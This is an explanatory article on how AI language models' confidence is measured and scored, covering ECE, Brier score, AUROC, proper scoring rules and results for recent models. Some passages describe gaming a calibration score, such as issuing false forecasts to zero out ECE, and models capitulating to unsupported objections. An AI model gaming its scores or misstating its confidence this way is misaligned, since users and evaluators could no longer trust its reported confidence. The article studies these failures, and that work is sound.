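# Testing Whether AI Models Stay Calibrated and Coherent Under Repetition, Variation and Pressure

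## What do calibration, coherence and stability mean for an AI model?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. People now ask these models about their symptoms, their contracts and what is likely to happen, and some of the answers are wrong. Users who cannot check every answer need to know which ones to doubt, and a model can help by giving the probability that its answer is right. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the answers are right. Coherence is how well a model's judgments agree with one another. A model can do well on both in a single test and then do badly when someone repeats the question, rewords it, adds a fact or merely objects. Stability, roughly, is doing equally well in all of these cases.

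This section uses one invented case to define the three terms. A woman has a swollen, painful calf two days after a long flight, and her doctor asks a model whether she has a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg. The model answers yes, with 70% confidence.

### How a model produces an answer

The model builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The pick is usually random, with more probable tokens more likely to be chosen, so the same question can get "yes" on one run and "no" on the next.

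A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives an example with five tokens at probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 is equivalent to squaring these numbers and rescaling them to sum to one, which raises the first to 0.734 and cuts the last to 0.003 without changing their order. The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero, and many services treat a setting of zero as an instruction to take the top token every time. Outputs can still vary at that setting. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and attributed the remaining differences between runs to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and changing load on the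 servers.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is working that comes before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this lets a system break a problem into smaller steps, though it uses more computation per question. The final "yes" therefore depends on random draws much earlier in the text. A trace that considers the flight immediately may lead to a different answer than one that starts from a pulled muscle.

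All these probabilities are for the next token. The probability that the next word is "yes" can't be assumed to be the probability that the patient has a clot, and researchers have developed several ways to derive the second from the first.

### Five ways of obtaining a confidence

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it, after it answers a question, for the probability that its answer is correct. This works with any model, including those that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface, but the numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a figure from 0 to 100 and got 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies.

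A tester with access to the token probabilities can instead combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens into a likelihood for the whole phrase. But the probability of a single diagnosis may be split among several phrases, such as "a clot", "a thrombosis" and "DVT", so a low likelihood for one phrase may show only that there were many ways to word the diagnosis.

To avoid this problem, the tester shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If "True" has 0.60 and "False" 0.20, the confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75.

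The fourth method is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of equivalent answers as its confidence. In an example from *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven equivalent answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. This method is slow. When Han, Shin and colleagues put quiz cases to GPT-5 for *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026), one run took 71 seconds on average and twenty runs took 1,768 seconds.

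Finally, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the numbers inside the network whether the model will be right. Running a probe takes less computation than generating a single token, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers. A probe may also pick up less about the model's internal state than it appears to. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with each other. In nine of eleven groups of factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe was informative.

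These five methods can give different results for the same model. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.086) between stated confidence and the other two signals they measured, sample agreement and probes. Which method works best also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues got the best results from stated confidence on gpt-oss-20b, and mostly from probes on Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore always about both the model and the method used to measure its confidence.

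The number can also refer to either the model's chance of solving the question or the chance that a particular answer is right. If the model gets the clot question right in 70 runs out of 100, its chance of solving the question is 0.70, but each answer is either right or wrong, so the ideal confidence in it is 1 or 0. Yang and colleagues call the first target capability calibration and the second response calibration, and a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out that counting agreement assumes that how often a model gives an answer equals the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. The software draws answers at random, and that randomness may not reflect doubt about the patient.

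### The properties, with one patient

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. If the woman has a clot, the model scores one out of one, and the 70% does not affect the score.

Calibration cannot be measured from a single patient. The tester has to collect, say, a hundred answers given with 70% confidence and check whether about seventy were correct. The result depends on which patients are included as well as on the model. Suppose fifty of the patients had just had surgery, and the model was right about 90% of them, while the other fifty were travellers, and it was right about half. The overall rate is 70%, so calibration looks perfect, but the confidence is twenty points too high for the travellers, including the woman with the swollen calf.

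A model's calibration is stable if its calibration error keeps the same size and direction when the tester repeats or varies the test. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time on every version of the test. It is miscalibrated, but a doctor using it can correct for the error by subtracting ten points. If the model is instead ten points too high under one wording and ten points too low under another, its average error is zero, but no single adjustment corrects both.

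Coherence means that the model's judgments about the woman are consistent with each other. If the model gives a 70% probability to a clot, it must give 30% to no clot, and it cannot give a clot above the knee a higher probability than a clot anywhere in the leg. If its probabilities break such rules, a bettor could use them to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the size of that profit. Unlike accuracy and calibration, this measure doesn't require outcomes, so a tester could apply it before anyone had scanned the leg.

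Consistency is agreement between runs of the same model on the same input. The medical literature distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement under identical conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement under conditions that differ in ways fixed beforehand. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adopts both terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the two, only repeatability is consistency as defined here.

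The model's answer and confidence should depend only on the facts of the case (the swelling, the flight) and should change when those facts do.

### Four tests and the right response to each

Each test alters the doctor's question in a different way.

| Test | What the tester does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Sends the identical question again | The answer stays the same |
| Change that preserves meaning | Writes "a long journey by air" for "a long flight" | Answer and confidence stay the same |
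| New evidence | Adds the result of a scan | Both move, by an amount that fits the scan's reliability |
| Objection without evidence | Replies "I don't think that's right" | Neither moves |

Matta and colleagues point out that someone who wants to be right as often as possible gives the most probable answer every time. An ideal model that is 70% confident in "yes" would therefore answer "yes" on every run, not on 70% of runs, and attach a confidence of 70% to it. Estimating its confidence by counting how often its answers agree would give 100%. Variation between runs is thus a fault in the answers, but it is also the information needed to estimate confidence by counting.

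When a model receives new evidence, its confidence should change by the right amount as well as in the right direction. Suppose the scan finds no clot, and that such scans miss 10% of clots and come back clear for 95% of patients without one. Of a hundred patients like this woman, 70 have a clot and the scan misses 7 of them; 30 have none and the scan clears 28.5. Seven of the 35.5 clear scans therefore miss a clot, or about 20%. The model should now answer no, with about 80% confidence. If it lowered the probability of a clot only from 70% to 55%, the change would be in the right direction but far too small. Direction is easier to test than amount. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), three model configurations moved by 18.6, 20.0 and 25.3 percentage points in the direction the new information supported. Whether these shifts were large enough depends on how strong the information was.

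An objection without evidence should change nothing, and a model that drops its answer in response has capitulated. If the doctor replies instead that the other calf is swollen too, the model should weigh that fact because it bears on the diagnosis.

A model that never changed its answers or its confidence would pass three of the four tests. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, which compared ten methods of estimating confidence on eleven models. One method was a probe that reads only the question. On two of the question sets, it scored a perfect 1.00 for giving equivalent answers the same confidence but 0.00 for giving different answers different confidence, because its input did not include the answers. Most of the other methods showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. A test of stability therefore needs some cases in which the model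 should change its answer or its confidence.

### How the properties come apart

A model can be consistent and wrong. Han and colleagues ran 94 ultrasound cases twenty times each on four models. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was almost as consistent as Gemini 3 Pro. Both scored a little under 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the most frequent answer was correct in 68 cases for Gemini 3 Pro and only 44 for GPT-4o, a large gap even though the sample is small. When GPT-4o was wrong, a doctor who asked it again would mostly have got the same mistake. Shyr and colleagues ran older models a hundred times per case and prompt, and found no correlation between repeatability and diagnostic accuracy.

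A model can also be coherent and badly informed. It might give the woman a 5% chance of a clot, a 95% chance of none and a 2% chance of a clot above the knee. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so no bettor could exploit them by logic alone. But if seven in ten such patients have clots, 5% is far too low.

A confidence measure can also be better calibrated than the alternatives and still be incoherent. Matta and colleagues compared three ways of getting a confidence from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and sample agreement was the best calibrated. They then took questions that require two steps and gave the model the answer to the first. This leaves less to get right, so confidence should not fall, but sample agreement fell on 31% of the questions. The estimates are coarse, with only sixteen samples per question, so some of these drops must be due to chance, though it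 is hard to know how many. Stated confidence fell on only 4.9% of questions, but this doesn't show that it is more coherent, because nearly all the stated values were close to certainty and had little room to differ.

A model can be calibrated but uninformative. If 20% of patients with a swollen calf have a clot, a model that gives every one of them a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to scan. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a rule that returned 0.5 for everything had a calibration error of zero and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Real models can have a similar problem. On 842 questions where Ghosh and colleagues could compare the signals directly, agreement among sampled answers had nearly double the calibration error of stated confidence, but about twice the power to separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence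 had a low calibration error because it stayed near the average success rate of 28%.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor has time to double-check 200 of its answers. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 200 least confident answers will contain about 20 of the 100 mistakes. An equally accurate model that usually gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones might have 90 of its mistakes in that group.

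Rabanser and colleagues make the same complaint about tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They argue that an average success rate does not distinguish an agent that fails on particular, recognisable tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Users need that distinction to decide whether to act on a result, check it or give the task to someone else. The researchers measured 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the latest. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, but consistency of outcome was still low for all the models. On customer-service tasks, newer models' confidence generally distinguished successes from failures better than older models' did. There was no such general improvement on a set of general assistant tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse than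 their predecessors.

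## How is calibration scored, and how does it differ from accuracy?

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 70%, and Model B gives every answer 95%. Model C gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 40%, and 16 of those are right. The three models are equally accurate, but only Model C's confidence helps identify which of its answers are more likely to be wrong.

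Researchers usually describe such differences with the expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score or AUROC. These measures often rank models differently.

### Expected calibration error

To compute the ECE, a tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

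Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the number in the whole test, and the sum runs over the groups. Model A has a single group with no gap, so its ECE is 0. Model B also has a single group, but its confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.70, so its ECE is 0.25. Model C has two groups. It is right on 54 of 60 answers in the first (90%) and 16 of 40 in the second (40%). Its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so its ECE is also 0. ECE does not measure Model C's ability to pick out its own mistakes.

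In practice, confidence takes many values, so testers divide the scale into ranges, called bins, and treat the answers in each bin as a group. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten equal bins plus an eleventh for answers given exactly 100% confidence. The choice of bins affects the result. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the same probe predictions had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

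### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence c and its outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − y)²

For Model C, each of the 54 right answers at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and each of the six wrong ones adds 0.81. Each of the 16 right answers at 40% adds 0.36 and each of the 24 wrong ones adds 0.16. The total is 15, which divided by 100 answers gives a score of 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.21 for Model A and about 0.27 for Model B.

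A standard formula splits the score and shows where these differences come from. In the version that *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) sets out, it reads:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy.
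- Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate.

The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three models, whatever confidence they assign. Model A scores 0.21. Model B's calibration error adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to its score. The accuracy of Model C's two groups is 20 points above and 30 points below the overall figure, so its resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which lowers its score to 0.15.

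A model can therefore have a better Brier score than another but worse calibration. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) cautions against reading the score as a measure of calibration alone, citing Hoessly (2025), whose *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* lists common errors of this kind in clinical research. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers had a better Brier score than stated confidence, 0.147 against 0.171, despite worse calibration. Its resolution was higher by 0.032, which outweighed a calibration term that was higher by about 0.006.

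Improving calibration alone can make a classifier's predictions worse overall. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for correcting image classifiers' probabilities that an earlier study had ranked best on a calibration measure. The method sorts a classifier's probabilities into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency observed in that bin, which erases any differences within it. On a set of pictures in 100 categories, the method cut the calibration term by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled. A smoother correction that Resin tested improved calibration less but kept accuracy at 77.3%.

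### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong answer, with ties counting as half. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cut-off. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

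Model C has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 96, and the two tie in 708. Each tie counts as half, so Model C's AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or 0.79. For Models A and B, every pair is a tie.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
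|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Always 70% | Always 95% | 90% on 60 answers, 40% on 40 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would score a perfect 1, although anyone who trusted those numbers would accept all its mistakes. Of the three measures, only the Brier score ranks Model C above Model A and Model A above Model B.

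### Proper scoring rules, and why ECE is not one

Developers can tune a model to whatever measure others will judge it by, so statisticians ask which scores reward honesty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

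The Brier score is strictly proper, and a line of algebra shows why. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the reported probability. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 95% raises it by 0.0625.

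ECE gives no such protection. With unlimited data, an honest forecaster has an ECE of zero, but so does one who always reports the overall success rate. On a test of ordinary size, the honest forecaster can even score worse. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true chances of many events are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster reports a different number for almost every event, so if the tester groups only identical forecasts, almost every group holds a single event. That event either happened or did not, so the gap between forecast and outcome is at least a third. A forecaster who always reports 50% has all the events in one group, and the gap between 50% and the share of events that happened shrinks towards zero as events accumulate.

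Wider bins reduce this advantage but don't remove it. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate that in a similar example with m bins, luck alone makes the honest forecaster's error larger than the constant forecaster's by a factor of roughly √m, or about three for ten bins. They also scored versions of an image classifier using 5 bins and then 2,000, and the versions that looked better calibrated with 5 bins looked worse with 2,000.

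A forecaster who makes predictions one after another can go further and repair a bad record by making false predictions later. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes this strategy in general terms. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of heads to each of 100 tosses of a fair coin, and by bad luck 55 come up heads, a gap of five percentage points. The forecaster then gives 50% to ten events that are certain not to happen. The record at 50% is now 55 out of 110, which is exactly half, so the ECE is zero. Under the Brier score, each of those ten false reports would receive a penalty of 0.25, while an honest 0% would receive none.

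Hartline and colleagues built a calibration measure without this weakness for events that a tester scores all at once. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a random point, adds up the errors in each bin and squares the totals. Luck adds the same expected amount to the score however the forecasts are binned, so a forecaster gains nothing by grouping events together. For predictions made in sequence, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that no measure can be perfectly truthful and also meet the basic requirements of a calibration measure, although approximately truthful ones are possible.

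ECE can still be useful for describing a model that nobody has tuned to it. But it is a poor training target, and a low value means little unless we also know how much the confidences vary.

### A good score from question difficulty alone

Reporting ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together would expose the faults in Models A and B, but it can still miss a serious fault, as a simulation by Xia and colleagues shows.

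They simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question had a difficulty drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each of its answers was right with a probability of one minus the difficulty. One confidence estimator reported that probability for all ten answers without using the answers themselves. It reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, which many real methods would not match.

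The simulation's numbers can also be derived mathematically. For a question with success chance s, the expected Brier score is s(1 − s), which averages 1/6 over an even spread of difficulty. Right answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong answers mostly from hard ones, so if we pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in five pairs out of six. This advantage comes entirely from comparing answers to different questions. Confidence is the same for all ten answers to any one question, so the AUROC within a question would be 0.5.

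How much this matters depends on the user's problem. A doctor with a hundred patients and time to review twenty would benefit from knowing which cases are hard. But a doctor who asks about one patient twice and gets two diagnoses would see the same confidence beside both, which wouldn't help in choosing between them. Under standard scores, an estimator gets credit for identifying hard cases but no penalty for failing to distinguish between answers to the same case, so Xia and colleagues added measures that compare confidence across different answers and wordings.

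They also tried a much cruder estimator, which randomly gave each answer a confidence of either 0% or 100%, with easier questions more likely to get 100%. It was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.33, yet its AUROC was 0.67. An AUROC somewhat above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything about the answers themselves.

### When accuracy and calibration part

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, in which a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which that person will die, and estimates the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. The true probabilities come from official US life tables. Ten of the eleven models had accuracies between 53.0% and 54.5%, close to the best possible average of 56.8%. The ECEs of those ten models ranged from 0.025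 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model that was about 80% confident on average.

A more accurate model can be worse calibrated than a less accurate one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated than Gemini 3 but got only 41% right.

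Both comparisons are between models on a fixed test. Stability describes how consistently one model performs as the test changes. The model's accuracy can hold steady while its calibration changes, or the reverse.

A model can switch from overconfident to underconfident without any change in its accuracy, ECE, Brier score or AUROC. For example, a model might be right 70% of the time under two wordings of the same questions, but give every answer 80% confidence under the first wording and 60% under the second. It goes from ten points overconfident to ten points underconfident, yet under both wordings the ECE is 0.10, the Brier score is 0.22 and the AUROC is 0.5. A clinic that accepts answers with at least 75% confidence and sends the rest to a specialist would accept every answer under the first wording and none under the second, though the answers are equally accurate.

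The ECE does not detect the reversal because it uses the size of each gap but not its sign. The simplest remedy is to also report confidence minus accuracy, as Michael and colleagues do, which gives +0.10 and −0.10 here. However, errors in opposite directions cancel, so the difference is zero for a model that is ten points too confident on half of a test and ten points too cautious on the other half. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids this by splitting calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts, which always add up to the total and would be 0.05 each in this example.

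Now suppose a model's accuracy changes instead, from 90% on one set of questions to 60% on a harder set, and its confidence also falls from 90% to 60%. The ECE is zero on both sets, so the model's calibration is stable by the definition in the previous section. Users get four times as many wrong answers on the harder set, though they can tell from the model's lower confidence to expect more errors. Despite its stable calibration, the model is no longer accurate enough for a task that needs nine right answers in ten.

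The Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.24 here, and the whole increase comes from the uncertainty term. A tester who saw only the total score would wrongly conclude that the confidences had become much worse. Comparing Brier scores across tests of different difficulty makes sense only after splitting them into their parts.

### Must a coherent forecaster be calibrated?

All of these scores require someone to find out which answers were right, but tests of coherence do not. An old theorem in statistics can seem to show that coherence guarantees calibration, which would save testers much of that work.

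*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a weather forecaster who gives a probability each evening that it will rain the next day. The forecaster is a coherent Bayesian, meaning that he starts with probabilities for every possible course of events, all obeying the laws of probability, and revises them only by taking account of what has happened. A rule that uses only information available the evening before might select, for example, all the days for which he gives rain a chance of about 30%. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, if any such rule goes on selecting days without end, the share of rainy days among them and his average forecast for them will converge.

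The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. Each day, the outcome minus the forecast has an expected value of zero under the forecaster's own probabilities, whatever happened before. He therefore expects his errors to cancel in the long run, on any set of days he could have chosen in advance.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews how the result changes when forecasters don't learn the outcomes as they go. Without this feedback, forecasters who regard a set of events as interchangeable expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. A forecaster who suspects that many of the forecasts rely on the same bad source has no reason to expect the errors to cancel. A language model that answers test questions in separate conversations gets no feedback between them, so this weaker result applies.

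Dawid thought the theorem exposed a fault in the theory of coherence. Suppose that, over many years, it has rained on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. The sensible reaction is to start giving 20% in such cases. But the forecaster's probabilities already took that record into account, so the correction means abandoning the probabilities he started with. Worse, a coherent forecaster has to give zero probability to being miscalibrated forever, even though this could happen. Dawid concluded that people should hold their own probabilities as tentatively as they would the output of a statistical system, and replace them when they clearly fail, even though doing so is incoherent.

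The simplest objection to relying on the theorem is that it guarantees calibration only according to the forecaster's own probabilities. Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, so they must expect perfect calibration, but they will probably be wrong within days. Kadane did not think it unreasonable to expect calibration in the infinitely long run, but he asked what finite record should convince forecasters that they are miscalibrated, since no finite record contradicts a claim about a limit.

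Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no choice of starting probabilities guarantees calibration, because for any choice there is a possible world in which the forecaster is miscalibrated. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, illustrates this with an adversary who controls the weather and makes it snow exactly when the forecast chance of snow is below one half, so that every forecast is badly wrong, whatever method produced it.

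Such worlds sound contrived, and the debate since has been about how rare they are. Dawid answered that any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences on which every computable method fails. Belot replied that each forecaster fails on typical sequences, in one standard topological sense of "typical". Neither result settles how rare these worlds are, because Dawid's relies on the probabilities of the forecasters whose reliability is in doubt, and Belot's sense of "typical" doesn't measure how often real weather follows such a sequence. Some philosophers have responded with more modest probabilities, which leave room for failure, but Gong et al. object that these can support growing certainty in false hypotheses.

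The objection holds even without an adversary. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that a predictor can be coherent and still miscalibrated, and that a test without the right answers cannot detect an error within a coherent set of beliefs, however large the error is. Counting a model's contradictions is therefore no substitute for checking its answers. A model can also have a low calibration error and still contradict itself. For example, it could give 60% to both a statement and its denial in one case, and 40% to both in another. Over many such pairs, it might be right as often as its average confidence implies.

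## How well calibrated are current models across subjects and tasks?

Developers publish a system card, a report on testing, with each major new model. Two system cards from September 2026 have sections on honesty and factual errors, but neither section reports a calibration error. Both count mistakes and refusals to answer. These counts don't measure calibration, because a model can make fewer mistakes than its predecessor and still state 99% confidence in its wrong answers.

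OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra made any error in these conversations and how often it repeated the reported error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither measure uses the model's confidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, comes closer to a test of calibration. It reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that a model must answer from memory or decline. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, which means it got at most 21.5%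 of the questions wrong. It answered more questions than the earlier Mythos 5 but gained about as many wrong answers as right ones, so its score was about the same. This kind of score can show that a model answers too readily, but a wrong answer lowers it by the same amount whether the model was 60% or 99% confident.

Calibration research lags behind model releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after that card, while most of the studies below tested models from 2025 or earlier. Rabanser and colleagues' more recent tests of agents found newer models better calibrated, so the errors reported below may be larger than those of the best models of late 2026.

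Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions released in January 2025, is one of the benchmarks that collect a model's confidence in each answer. In the first results, GPT-4o got about 3% of the questions right and had a calibration error of about 90 percentage points, close to the maximum possible. But the organisers had accepted questions only if leading models, including GPT-4o, failed them, which makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and 800 are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but a test built from the 200 questions it got wrong would show a gap of 80 points between its confidence and its accuracy.

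### Before and after post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is called a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people want, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely.

Base models can be well calibrated. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and treated the probability a model gave each letter as its confidence in that answer. Their large models were fairly well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made calibration worse.

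OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from 2023, showed that post-training can make a model less well calibrated. On part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4's token probabilities rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, attribute this effect to rewards that are not proper scoring rules. Pretraining uses a proper score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so a model scores best on average when its probabilities match the true chances. Suppose instead that a model is rewarded for right answers, and that answer A has a 70% chance of being right and B has 30%. A model that picks A and B in those proportions is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a model that always picks A is right 70% of the time.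 The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of picking A towards 1, although A's chance of being right is still 70%.

If post-training only sharpens the probabilities in this way, a simple correction should undo much of the miscalibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature adjustment made their post-trained model fairly well calibrated again.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found the same gap across 30 openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer. On eight multiple-choice tasks, when the models were not asked to state their confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities was 0.122 for base models and 0.294 for instruction-tuned models, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

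The gap was smaller for stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for instruction-tuned ones. This comparison is harder to interpret because the prompts differed. Base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores of 4 and 5, or 5 and 6, out of ten, while instruction-tuned models saw at most one format example, with a score of 2. In a separate test, example scores affected the confidence a model gave, so the examples may explain part of the difference.

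Newer model versions were not reliably better calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell from 0.258 to 0.204 between the first two versions of Mistral 7B, but it hardly changed between Qwen2.5 (0.144) and Qwen3 (0.151).

### Reasoning models and longer reasoning

The models in those comparisons mostly answered directly. Writing a reasoning trace first could reveal reasons for doubt, which a model could use to lower its confidence. Mei and colleagues tested whether this happens in four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, using four prompt styles and five question sets.

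The models often gave more than 85% confidence to wrong answers. On ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and five of the harder MMLU subjects, this raised expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly, because all four models were right more than 90% of the time. Calibration was much worse on StrategyQA (questions that need several unstated steps), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Every model got less than 40% of SimpleQA right. SimpleQA includes only questions that GPT-4 got wrong at least once, so this selection may explain some of the overconfidence there, though less directly than if the questions had been chosen using the tested models' own errors.

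Prompt style made little difference on average. Asking for step-by-step work has often helped older models, but reasoning models work that way by default.

To test longer reasoning, the researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort and averaged the two models' results. More reasoning improved accuracy and calibration overall, but the effect depended on the questions. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and cut the ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence also rose, by about five points, and calibration improved because accuracy rose faster. On StrategyQA, neither accuracy nor calibration changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose much more, perhaps because more reasoning can't supply facts the models never learned.

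Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the model's average confidence. More reasoning raised average confidence in these wrong answers by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The paper's summary, that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning, is therefore true only of some questions. A user who turns up the reasoning effort on a hard science problem will probably get a better answer and a somewhat more reliable confidence estimate. On a question about an obscure date, the user will probably get the same wrong answer with higher stated confidence.

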